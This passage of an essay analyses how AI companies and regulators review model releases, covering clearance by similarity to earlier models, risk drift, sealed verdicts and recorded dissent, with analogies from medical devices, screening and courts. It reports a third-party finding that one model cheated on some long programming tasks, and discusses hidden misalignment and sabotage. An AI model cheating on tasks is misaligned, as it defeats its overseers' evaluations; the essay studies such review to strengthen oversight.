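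A company that uses this rule has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It then doesn't have to bring in independent outsiders to evaluate the new model for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. The exemption therefore removes the reviewers most likely to provide separate evidence. The company's own staff make the comparison, and they probably also cleared the reference model.

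### The case for relying on an earlier model

Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A team that does one evaluation at a time could complete about 12 a year. If its company released 24 versions that year and treated them all alike, each would get about ten business days, and a minor update would take as much of the team's time as a major new model. The Code therefore says that companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos presented this rule as one of several clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

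An earlier model's use after release can also provide evidence that no test before release can. If millions of people have used a model for a year without serious harm, that is a reason to expect the same of a version with slightly different training. Reviewers who ignored that record would be discarding useful information, as Banerjee's diners did when they ignored their own.

The danger is that reviewers take the similarity for granted. Suppose the company now reviews Larch 2. After Ana and Ben approved the original Larch, the odds that it was safe were 64:1. If Ana assumes that Larch 2 is exactly as safe, she starts at 64:1 instead of 4:1. A bad signal lowers her odds to 16:1, which is still above the 9:1 she needs, so she approves Larch 2 whatever she finds. Everyone after her does the same, so no stage of this review works as a check, whereas two stages did in the first review.

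Ana doesn't need much doubt to avoid this. She will hold Larch 2 after a bad signal if her starting odds are below 36:1. If the changes have made Larch's record irrelevant, the odds go back to 4:1. If she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance of that, her starting odds fall below 36:1 and her own signal affects her decision again. So the earlier approval can replace a new review only if the company is very sure that nothing important has changed.

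### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In one of the cases METR reviewed in March 2026, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR had confidential information about the changes in scale and training, as well as results from its own tests. It concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one.

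METR classed this as a minor issue. Anthropic had other arguments about its training, so the objection weakened one argument for the company's conclusion but did not overturn the conclusion.

Some of METR's test results show why the comparison was doubtful. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, although METR warned that it had not compared the two rates rigorously. Cheating on a task is very different from having a dangerous goal, but it is the kind of tendency that Anthropic hoped would stay the same between versions. An outsider who knew only the version numbers would have had little reason to expect a difference.

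Anthropic's report also listed claims that would have to remain true for its conclusion to cover later models. METR mostly agreed with the list but wanted Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. A new model could therefore behave exactly like its predecessor and still be more dangerous because of where people use it. Listing the claims in advance is good practice because later reviewers can check each one instead of asking whether two models seem alike.

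In its August Risk Report, Anthropic still used its experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also listed as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, experience with smaller models is least reliable when a company makes a large jump in scale.

### How small increases add up

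Even if every comparison is accurate, a series of them can lead to a level of risk that no reviewer would have approved. Suppose the original model's risk is 1, a company clears each new model if it carries at most 10% more risk than the one before it, and each successor adds the full 10%.

| Successor | Risk | Increase over the model before | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
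| Second | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| Fifth | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| Eighth | 2.14 | 10% | 114% |
| Tenth | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

When each successor carries 1.1 times the risk of the model before it, the tenth carries about 2.6 times the original risk, yet it passed the same test as the first successor. Its reviewers can cite ten approvals in a row, although only the original model got a full review.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If the company compares each model with the original instead of the previous release, the second successor is 21% riskier and fails the test, so it needs a full review. With a looser limit, such as 50%, the fifth successor would be the first to need one.

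A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to measure. Suppose the original model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. The first successor would complete it in 11%, and a tester would need roughly 15,000 attempts with each model to detect that difference reliably. The tenth successor would complete it in 26%, and 100 attempts with each model would usually be enough to show that it completes the task more often than the original. A tester who compared only neighbouring versions, using 100 attempts with each, could attribute every increase to chance.

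Real risk does not have to rise with each release, and better safeguards can lower it. But companies usually release new models because those models can do more, so increases in capability will probably add up over time.

The three sets of rules protect against drift in different ways. Anthropic compares a new release with the models it has already analysed, not just the latest one, so small gains add up until the company judges the total significant and publishes an analysis. That analysis then becomes part of the baseline, and drift could return if Anthropic checked only whether the model was much riskier than the last one it analysed. The regular Risk Reports guard against this because they must assess the absolute level of remaining risk.

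The European Code seems to rule out long chains of models cleared by similarity, though not explicitly. Apart from models that predate the chapter, a reference model must have had a full assessment, and a model that a company clears by similarity has skipped part of one. At OpenAI, the High threshold is a fixed standard, so a model that goes through the usual tests cannot be cleared merely because it resembles its predecessor. But the framework does not specify whether a fine-tuned version that skipped the tests can serve as the starting point for another exempt version.

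A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. More models go to full review, and if reviewers misjudged the original model, every comparison with it repeats their mistake.

### Medical devices cleared by similarity

American regulators have used a rule of this kind for decades. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new medical device if it shows the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have entered the market the same way, and some chains of predicates lead back to devices sold before 1976. Those devices have much the same role as models that were on the European market before July 2025.

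*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) describes how devices gradually change along these chains. Each new device differs slightly from its predicate, perhaps in material, power source or the part of the body it is meant for, and then becomes a predicate itself. According to the study, researchers have identified this process as one cause of well-known failures, including those of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

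*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) traced such chains for meshes, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes had each led to more than 100 later devices. One of them, Mersilene Mesh, dated from before 1976 and had 183 descendants. The researchers looked in the FDA's public database for the evidence behind the eleven. Two were too old to have any safety information there, and six had no summary on file. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details and no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but manufacturers and doctors could not have found the original evidence in the database.

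It is harder to establish whether clearance by similarity leads to more failures. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) counted 5,362 recalls of devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Of these, 97% involved 510(k) devices, but nearly all devices take this route, so a high share is expected. Figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), a systematic review, imply that from 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared about 12,100 devices through 510(k) and approved about 170 new ones through premarket approval, its most rigorous process. The review also cites a study of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, of which 71% involved 510(k) devices, a surprisingly low share given how common those devices are.

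Recall rates are more useful than shares, and they are evidence against the worry. Dubin and colleagues estimated that 12.6% of 510(k) devices would be recalled within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. More recently, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), and that only 0.3% had a recall of the most serious kind.

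These results don't show that a lighter review is safer. Premarket approval is intended for the highest-risk devices, such as those that keep a patient alive, and a fault in one of them is more likely to force a recall than a fault in a simple surgical tool. Regulators and doctors may also watch these high-risk devices more closely. To isolate the effect of the review, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes.

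Some high-risk devices went through the lighter 510(k) process. Of the 80 devices in the 2005–2009 study that had 510(k) clearance and were later subject to the most serious type of recall, 13 belonged to the class that is supposed to get premarket approval. The researchers suggested that premarket approval might have revealed some of the risks sooner, but acknowledged that the trials it requires may be too small to detect rare malfunctions.

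Evidence on repeated modifications supports the worry about drift more directly. After a high-risk medical device receives premarket approval, its manufacturer can apply to change it through a "supplement" instead of seeking a new original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. The FDA cited device design as the cause of 23 of the 43 recalls of that kind.

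This finding is the closest parallel to an AI company repeatedly updating a model it has already cleared, but it is only a correlation. Manufacturers may modify complicated devices more often, and such devices would probably have more recalls anyway. A manufacturer might also apply for a change because it had already noticed a problem. Even so, an AI company could easily use the finding by counting the updates since a model's last full review and treating a high count as a reason for another full review.

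Manufacturers can also use a recalled device as a predicate under 510(k), which *Identification of predicate creep* lists among the problems researchers have raised. Later devices may not share the part that failed, but someone has to check, and in a long chain the people responsible for the latest device may not know which ancestor was recalled. For AI models, the European Code gives a company six months after a reference model loses its status to find another suitable reference or carry out the parts of the review it skipped. This prevents companies from relying on a discredited approval indefinitely, but six months is a long time in AI, and the Code does not require the company to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime.

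## Blind first judgements and the order of review

A reviewer cannot defer to an approval they don't know about. The most direct remedy for deference is a blind first judgement, in which each reviewer writes down a verdict before learning what anyone else concluded. The reviewer also has to be blind to conclusions about the model's predecessors, because once Ana started from the verdict on the original Larch, she approved Larch 2 regardless of what she found.

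### What to hide

A company could keep a later reviewer from seeing the earlier verdicts, the names of the people who gave them, or the evidence. Of these, only hiding the verdicts prevents an information cascade.

Carla, the third reviewer of Larch, approves because two earlier approvals have raised the odds of it being safe to 64:1. If the company removes the names, she still sees two approvals and still approves. Anonymity can help a reviewer who is afraid to contradict someone senior, but the approvals are still evidence that the model is safe. The Harvard grant reviewers often changed their scores even though everyone was anonymous.

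A cascade is more likely when people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, which is the situation Bikhchandani and colleagues warn about. A company creates this situation when it tells its directors that the experts approved but withholds the test results.

In a chain of vetoes, the file reaches Carla only if Ana and Ben approved it. Even if their verdicts are deleted from the file, she can infer them from being asked for hers. To keep her blind, the company has to send the file to all five reviewers at once, or keep passing it on after a hold until everyone has judged. *Crowd Learning without Herding* deals with a similar difficulty. In its model, a planner decides how much to reveal about earlier choices, and wants later people to keep gathering their own evidence. But rational people understand the planner's policy, so they can learn something even when the planner reveals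 nothing.

### A procedure for sealed verdicts

A company could run a blind first judgement in six steps:

1. Someone compiles a file of evidence. It covers the tests, their results and known weaknesses, and the safeguards, but contains no conclusion or recommendation.
2. Each reviewer reads the file alone and submits a sealed verdict, with a probability that the model is safe enough to release and the main reasons for it.
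3. When every verdict is in, the company discloses them all at once, together with the conclusions of the staff who did the testing.
4. The reviewers discuss the model, starting with the points on which they differ most.
5. Each reviewer records a second verdict and explains any change. The first one stays in the file.
6. Whoever makes the decision receives both sets of verdicts.

One objection to blind first judgements is that a safety report is supposed to argue for a conclusion, and a reader who sees only test scores may not understand why a particular score is reassuring. Reviewers might address this by reading the facts, sealing a verdict, and only then reading the argument. Anthropic's policy already divides the contents of a Risk Report into factual information, such as test results and protections, and risk analyses, which contain the company's reasoning and conclusions.

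The facts would still give hints, because the choice of tests reflects what the drafters thought was important. It would help to have someone other than the drafters compile the file, and to let reviewers ask for missing results.

Another objection is that blind reviewers lose the benefit of their colleagues' expertise. A director who judges a technical file alone may misread it, and people in one laboratory experiment made better decisions when they could see how others had read the same data. The director therefore gives a second, final verdict after hearing from the specialists, and loses only the time spent forming the first.

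The company should still keep the first verdicts, because agreement after a discussion can be misleading. The Harvard competition suggested that the people who hold their views most firmly are not always the most accurate, so a record of only the second round might reflect the views of whoever was hardest to persuade.

### Five signals are better than five vetoes

In the review of Larch, with starting odds of 4:1, signals that are right 80% of the time and a threshold of 9:1, only the first two of the five reviewers in the chain used their signals. Blind first judgements could let a company use the other three signals as well.

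Now suppose all five reviewers honestly report their signals in sealed verdicts, and the company pools them. A good signal still multiplies the odds by four, and a bad one divides them by four. Three good signals and two bad ones bring the odds to 16:1, and the company releases Larch. With two good and three bad, the odds are 1:1 and it holds the model. The company therefore releases any model that gets at least three good signals. The figures below are average losses per model reviewed, where wrongly holding one safe model counts as a loss of 1.

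| Procedure | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of approvals | 4% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Five vetoes, each cast on the reviewer's own signal | 0.03% | 33% | 0.54 |
| Five sealed signals, release if three or more are good | 5.8% | 94% | 0.15 |
| Five sealed signals, release if four or more are good | 0.7% | 74% | 0.22 |

Pooling cuts the loss by more than half, mainly because the company holds fewer safe models, but it also lets through slightly more unsafe ones. A company that finds this unacceptable can require four good signals, and will then hold fewer safe models and release fewer unsafe ones than the chain does. Requiring four also minimizes the loss if an unsafe release is 20 times as bad as holding a safe model.

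Giving each of the five reviewers a veto works worst, although they are just as independent as the reviewers who seal their verdicts. One bad signal among five is weak evidence of danger, but under this rule it overrides the other four. Independence helps only if the company then combines the signals.

The company also has to combine the reviewers' judgements correctly. A reviewer with a good signal would put the probability that Larch is safe at 94%, and one with a bad signal would put it at 50%. If four signals are good and one is bad, the average is 85%. A company that averaged the probabilities would hold the model, because 85% is below the 90% (odds of 9:1) needed for release, even though the five signals together imply odds of 256:1 that the model is safe. Averaging would release only models with five good signals, as would giving each of the five reviewers a veto.

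Averaging the reviewers' probabilities is a mistake because each one already includes the starting odds, and an average doesn't add up the separate evidence. The company should instead divide each reviewer's odds by the starting odds, which shows how far that reviewer's evidence moved the odds, and then multiply the starting odds by all the results. Reviewers therefore have to agree on the starting odds, or at least state their own. A less accurate reviewer should also move the odds less. Someone who is right only 60% of the time should move them by a factor of 1.5, not four.

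Multiplying in this way assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same tests, the result makes the company far too confident. Suppose the tests mislead all five reviewers at once for one model in ten, although each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall. The expected loss is then 0.29 with pooling and 0.43 with the chain. The company releases 89% of safe models with pooling and 71% with the chain, but about 11% of unsafe ones with either. Sealed verdicts can keep one reviewer's chance error from blocking a safe model, but they do almost nothing to stop the release of a dangerous model that all the tests have missed.

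### Second readers of mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers the best field evidence on blinding. In many European programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and either can propose recalling her for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 Dutch screens in which the second reader did not know the first one's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women (21% more) and found another 82 cancers (13% more).

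To measure the effect of blinding, researchers have to compare blinded second readers with second readers who can see the first decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the decision, a step known as arbitration.

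Second readers were influenced by first readers' decisions to recall women, but not by their decisions to clear them. At a woman's first screen, if the first reader had recalled her, the second also did so 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time whether or not they could see the decision. Copying a recall does harm because two matching recalls usually bypass arbitration, so the case misses the closer look that a disagreement would have prompted.

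Cooper and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones from the Netherlands, where there was no arbitration and a recall by either reader was enough.

| | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

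In England, blinding was associated with slightly fewer false alarms and no clear difference in the share of cancers caught. In the Netherlands, it caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. This is roughly what the Larch figures would suggest. Independent reviewers raise more alarms, both true and false, when one alarm decides the outcome, but independence can make the alarms more accurate when someone weighs the disagreements.

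The Dutch result is more worrying for release reviews. A first reader's recall was final there, so the extra recalls made under blinding were probably of women whom the first reader had cleared. Without blinding, some second readers seem to have held back from recalling a woman because the first reader had cleared her, and reviewers in an AI company might defer to an earlier approval in the same way. English second readers showed no such tendency.

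The English comparison is also open to doubt. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.1% against 5.3%), and copying can't explain that difference because they decided first. Centres that use blinding may have better readers or different patients. Cooper and colleagues got a similar result for recalls at six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to be the whole explanation. The Dutch comparison is cleaner because radiologists switched between the two methods every month.

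Screening readers judge thousands of cases a year and eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. Release reviewers have neither advantage, so the effects may not be the same size for them. FDA advisory committee votes are more like release decisions, but even after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, committee members heard each other's views before they voted.

### Why a sealed verdict may not be honest

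A blinded reviewer cannot see the earlier verdicts but still wants to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, modelled experts who, like Ana and Ben in the example of reputational herding, care only about what observers think of their ability. If an expert's signals are right with probability r, and the expert knows no more about their own ability than the observers do, honest reporting is possible only when the starting probability lies between 1 − r and r.

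Larch is exactly at the edge of that range, with an 80% chance of being safe and reviewers who are right 80% of the time. A reviewer with a bad signal thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and so has nothing to gain by lying. If the starting odds of safety were 5:1 instead of 4:1, the same reviewer would think Larch was probably safe and the bad signal a mistake. Reporting the signal would probably look like incompetence later. All five reviewers would therefore write "approve" in their sealed verdicts, whatever they had found, and the company would have no information to pool.

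This is a serious limit, because companies mostly review models they expect to pass. Asking for probabilities may not solve it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a version of the model in which experts could give finely graded answers but in equilibrium used only two. They suggest that explicit rewards would help, and these could depend on what other experts report. A company might judge its reviewers on whether they found the weak points in the evidence rather than on whether the model later caused trouble. A reviewer known to lean against release can also be useful when everyone else expects approval, because they have less reason to hide a bad signal, but their objection gives the company no information if they would object to any model.

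Reviewers who care only about whether the company decides well have no such reason to hide a bad signal. Most real reviewers presumably also care about not looking wrong.

### Asking reviewers one at a time

Having five people review a model without seeing each other's verdicts takes more work than having them review it in sequence when three of them barely look. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, studied how a group should decide when its members want the same outcome but gathering evidence takes effort. The best procedure is to select people one at a time, at random, and have each examine the question and report their findings without knowing their place in the sequence or what anyone else reported. Under these conditions, it is an equilibrium for everyone to do the work and report truthfully.

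Reviewers who don't know their place in the order have more reason to read the file carefully, because a reviewer who knew that four colleagues had already agreed could assume that a fifth report would change nothing, and might skim. Reviewers can also infer from being asked that the question is still open, since the procedure stops once the group is confident enough. Among procedures that always make the best use of the reports they collect, the best one requires less confidence to stop after each additional report.

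Even a simple stopping rule would reduce the number of reviewers Larch's company needs from five to an average of 3.6, without changing any of its decisions. The company would release the model as soon as it had three good signals, or hold it as soon as it had three bad ones, without consulting the remaining reviewers.

Gershkov and Szentes also found that if gathering evidence takes little enough effort, the group does better with a procedure that sometimes ignores what the reports imply. Presumably the threat of a bad decision gives people a reason to work. An AI company could hardly commit to releasing a model that its own reviewers thought unsafe, so this part of the theory has little practical use. *Information Acquisition in Committees* points out that an earlier version of the work was also limited to cases where the group would be indifferent between its options if it had no evidence.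 Larch is not such a case, since at 4:1 the company would hold it.

Hiding reviewers' places in the order of review would be hard in a company where everyone knows the launch date and who sits on which committee. It is also not enough if reviewers can still see a tally of earlier decisions. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck ran an experiment in which people did not know their place in the line, but saw how many predecessors had invested and not how many had declined. Some people ignored their own signals and declined as well, although in theory this should not have happened.

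### Who should speak first

Some companies will keep a chain of reviewers, and even after sealed verdicts, someone has to speak first in the discussion. One old rule is that the most junior person goes first. In the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases so that they would not have to contradict the chief. Ottaviani and Sørensen tested this rule in their model and found that it is not always best.

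If the starting odds are even and everyone knows how accurate each expert is, an expert speaks honestly only when their own signal is strong enough to cancel what earlier speakers have revealed. When the best expert speaks first, no weaker expert's signal is strong enough alone, so those signals are lost. Starting with juniors avoids this, but several juniors who agree may keep a more able colleague from speaking honestly.

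In one of their examples, four experts are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, so their signals multiply or divide the odds of "safe" by about 1.7, 1.8, 2.8 and 5. If they speak in that order and the first two say "safe", the odds reach 3:1. An "unsafe" signal from the third expert would divide those odds by only 2.8, so this expert says "safe" whatever they found. If the fourth then says "unsafe", the odds fall to 0.6:1 and the group decides against "safe". But if the third expert's hidden signal was "safe", the four signals together favour "safe" by about 1.7:1.

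The group avoids the error if the third and fourth experts swap places. The strongest expert's objection brings the odds back to 0.6:1, close enough to even for the 74% expert to speak honestly and reverse the decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen turn this into a modified rule in which the group hears people from junior to senior but leaves anyone who would merely agree until the end. The rule works if only one person has to be moved. In some groups of five or more people with similar ability, no order works, because two matching opinions outweigh any single signal and the last three people follow. The group then errs whenever those three all had the opposite signal.

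They also proved that making one member better informed can lead to worse decisions, even if the group changes its order in response. When the total strength of the evidence is fixed, one strong expert is better than several weak ones. Two signals that are each 80% accurate have the same combined strength as one that is 94% accurate, so a company that pays for evidence in proportion to its strength may get more value from one thorough study than from two quick ones.

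When the starting odds are uneven, as they usually are before a release, the stronger of two experts should often go first. Suppose that a model is 80% likely to be safe, and that one reviewer is right 75% of the time and the other 90%. If the weaker reviewer went first, they would say "safe" whatever their own signal. If the stronger reviewer goes first and reports a bad signal, the chance that the model is safe falls to 31%, and the weaker reviewer can then be honest. A good signal from the weaker reviewer would raise the chance to 57%. This would change the decision of a company that releases any model more likely to be safe than not, but not that of a company that requires 9:1 odds of safety. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis, likewise found that when two experts care about their careers, it is generally better for the senior one to speak first. Letting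 the experts choose when to speak was better still.

When reviewers have vetoes, the best order of review depends on which outcome the company most wants to avoid. Suppose one of Larch's five reviewers is right 92% of the time, the other four are right 80% of the time, and each decides as if their decision were final.

| Place of the 92% reviewer | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Expected cost |
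|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 92% | 0.21 |
| Second | 1.6% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Third or later | 0.3% | 59% | 0.33 |
| All five seal their signals and the company pools them | 1.6% | 93% | 0.09 |

To minimise its own costs, the company should have its best reviewer go first. If it mainly wants to stop unsafe releases, that reviewer should go third or later. Pooling the reviewers' judgements avoids most of this trade-off, because it releases as many safe models as putting the best reviewer first and as few unsafe ones as putting that reviewer later.

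### Making the early reviewers decide alone

A company that cannot blind all its reviewers could blind some of them. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied a policy of forcing a group of people, whom he called "guinea pigs", to decide early. Their choices reveal their own signals, which gives people who decide later more to learn from. Sgroi considered the policy both for a planner who cares about everyone and for a firm selling a product. A firm can use promotions in the same way, to get some customers to choose before a herd has formed.

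To apply the idea to Larch, suppose some reviewers judge it independently, and the board then sees their verdicts, adds its own signal and decides. With one such reviewer, the expected cost is 0.36, the same as for the chain. With two it is 0.27, with three 0.19, and with four 0.15, which matches the result of pooling all five signals. Adding two blind reviewers to the first would give a company more than half of the possible reduction.

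In a market, people who choose first as guinea pigs are worse off because they can't learn from other people's experience. In a release review, early verdicts can be provisional, so reviewers can revise a poor first guess. Blind first judgements therefore do less harm in a review than in a market.

### What courts show

Judges also vote in sequence, and their votes are on record. *Dissent Aversion and Sequential Voting in the Brazilian Supreme Court* (Lopes, 2019) relies on the fact that the court's voting order changes in nearly every case, partly because the judge who reports on the case is chosen at random. The court has 11 members, so once six agree, the result is settled. In cases from 1990 to 2015, judges who voted after that point were significantly less likely to dissent.

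A cascade doesn't explain this well, because its effect wouldn't depend on whether the outcome was already settled. Lopes attributes it to the drawbacks of dissenting, such as having to write a separate opinion and annoying one's colleagues. Judges seem unwilling to accept these drawbacks when their votes can't change the outcome. Reviewers who can only advise, after an executive has already decided, are in much the same position as the late judges, while reviewers with a veto are better placed because they can still change the outcome.

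The US Supreme Court used to follow a version of the Sanhedrin's rule. Ottaviani and Sørensen recount that the justices discussed a case from the most senior down and then voted from the most junior up, reportedly so that juniors would not feel pressured by their elders' votes. *Passing and Strategic Voting on the US Supreme Court* describes a later practice in which the justices state their views and vote in one round, starting with the chief justice.

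Dissent is common on that court even though senior justices speak first. Lopes cites a count in which 57.4% of its cases had at least one dissenting vote, and attributes this to the justices' light workload, their clerks, and a culture that expects disagreement. None of these figures compares the same court under both orders, so they cannot show how much difference a juniors-first rule would make. They suggest that how easy it is to dissent matters at least as much as the order of speaking.

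### Moving Anthropic's external review

Anthropic aims to finish external review before its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider a Risk Report. This is worthwhile because directors would hear an outside opinion while still forming their own.

The change would not make the outsiders' judgement blind, because they would still receive a report containing Anthropic's conclusions after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it. Under the policy, they say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims. That is a good way to collect criticism, but it does little to show what they would have concluded alone. METR's reviews had the same weakness, because METR read Anthropic's conclusions first. The new order could even increase deference at the next stage, because the directors would see two favourable verdicts instead of one if the outsiders agreed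 with Anthropic.

Anthropic could avoid this by sending the factual part of the report to the outsiders and the directors at the same time. Each would seal a first verdict, and then everyone would read the analyses and one another's reasons. This would also save time. If an external review came first and used its full 30 days, it would take up the whole period Anthropic allows between the date a report describes and its publication, and the directors would not have begun.

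Secrecy need not prevent blind review. External reviewers already read a nearly complete version of the report, and at least 200 employees receive all of it. The company could recruit blind reviewers from those employees without widening access, though they would share more of its assumptions than outsiders do. A more serious limit is that the policy entitles reviewers to the report but not the raw test results, so they would all depend on the same account of the evidence.

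The policy also allows Anthropic to divide a report among several external reviewers according to their expertise. This keeps the work manageable and limits how much any one organisation learns. But if only one outsider reads each section, there is no second outside judgement to combine with theirs. Giving two reviewers the section with the most uncertain evidence would probably be worth the extra work and disclosure.

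The largest obstacle is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the decision before the report reaches the board and the Trust. Sealed verdicts from directors and outsiders could influence the decision only if those two officers received them before making it, which is earlier than Anthropic's stated aim would put them.

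## Recording dissent and testing the review

Sealed verdicts would require most AI companies to rebuild their reviews. A smaller change is to let anyone who doubts an approval explain why in writing, and to pass that on to the next reviewers. A written dissent can give them a reason to re-examine a particular point, which a series of approvals never does.

Suppose Carla, the third reviewer of Larch, distrusts the study in which novices with the model completed four of ten steps and novices with a search engine completed three. If she writes only that she has "concerns about biological risk", Dina learns very little. A useful record would have four parts:

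1. **The claim she disputes.** Larch gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons.
2. **Her evidence.** Each group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.
3. **Her probability that Larch is safe enough to release.** It was 98.5% before she examined the file and 94% afterwards.
4. **What would change her mind.** She would drop the objection if a study with 100 people in each group found almost no gap.

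The third part needs both figures. If Carla wrote only "94% safe", Dina would probably find it reassuring. Dina also needs the 98.5% that two earlier approvals had implied, because the drop shows that Carla's own evidence counted against Larch. Carla still approves Larch at 94%, so a company that takes written objections only from people who refuse to sign would never learn of her doubt.

Recording dissent differs from whistleblowing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a study of reprisals against its own staff in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study defines whistleblowing as the lawful disclosure of what an employee reasonably believes to be evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a specific danger to the public. Carla thinks her colleagues followed every rule but misjudged the evidence, so she is not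 accusing anyone of misconduct.

Whoever decides can read Carla's objection and release Larch anyway, so the objection is not a veto. One advantage is that a mistaken objection does not block a safe model, so reviewers can record fairly weak doubts without much risk.

### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

NRC staff can object to a draft through the "non-concurrence process", or to a settled position by filing a "differing professional opinion". The agency sped up both in March 2026, but its earlier directives explain the mechanics in unusual detail. Under the directive on non-concurrence from the NRC (2020), an objection went through six steps:

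1. The employee normally tried to settle the disagreement informally, then told their supervisor and the manager who was due to sign the document.
2. On a form, the employee gave reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and alternatives.
3. The supervisor read the form, could add comments, and sent it to everyone whose approval the document needed.
4. A coordinator agreed a summary of the issues with the employee. If the employee wanted a written answer, the coordinator wrote one that an independent reader could follow.
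5. The whole package went back to everyone on the approval list, and people who had already approved could withdraw their approval.
6. A manager above the signer decided how to respond. Only then, except in rare cases, could the signer issue the document.

The fifth step is the most valuable for an AI company to copy because it let a late objection reopen the earlier verdicts. Reviewers in a chain of approvals usually pass information only forward, so Ana and Ben never learn what Carla found.

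One weakness of the directive was that the official document could omit dissent. If the employee eventually agreed, the agency kept the form, but the document did not mention the objection. Employees could also ask to be removed from the approval list. Their supervisor then had to tell the signer and the other approvers about the disagreement, but someone who later read only the document would see no sign of it.

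The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* form has separate boxes for an employee who ended up agreeing, who still objected, or who accepted some changes but still objected. On one completed form, about an assessment of the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, the first two boxes are ticked with handwriting beside each, apparently because several people had objected and did not all reach the same view.

The NRC (2023) directive required more for differing professional opinions. The submitter had to describe the agency's position, explain the disagreement, predict what would happen if the agency did nothing, and rate the safety significance as high, medium or low. These requirements cover the first two parts of Carla's record well and the third only roughly. The required contents did not include what would change the submitter's mind.

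A panel, normally of three people, then examined the case. One member came from the submitter's list of names, if they had supplied one. The chair normally came from a different office, and the panel was supposed to exclude, as far as possible, anyone who had helped form the disputed position. It also had to ignore the submitter's motives and qualifications. The senior manager who made the decision did not have to follow the panel's report, but an employee who lost could appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

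### How often staff use them, and at what cost

Staff rarely use either procedure. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff formally object to about ten or fewer. The low number could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, which the rules encourage, or that they keep quiet.

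It is harder to say how often an objection changes a decision. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that the agency track every form, store the forms in one place and assess the process regularly. According to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*, the agency publishes how often staff use its dissent channel and how it resolves the disputes. Even with full records, a simple success rate would mislead, because managers can amend a document substantially without satisfying the objector.

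In a recent case at the NRC, an objection reached the commissioners but did not prevail. Staff told the commissioners, in a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspection findings are screened to separate minor problems from more serious ones. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved the new screening criteria on 25 March 2026.

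Staff have mixed views of the procedures. In a 2015 survey that the NRC study reports, 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998. About 62% were willing to use one of the two formal procedures and about 15% were not. Of those unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all employees believed that using the procedures damaged a career, and about half didn't know.

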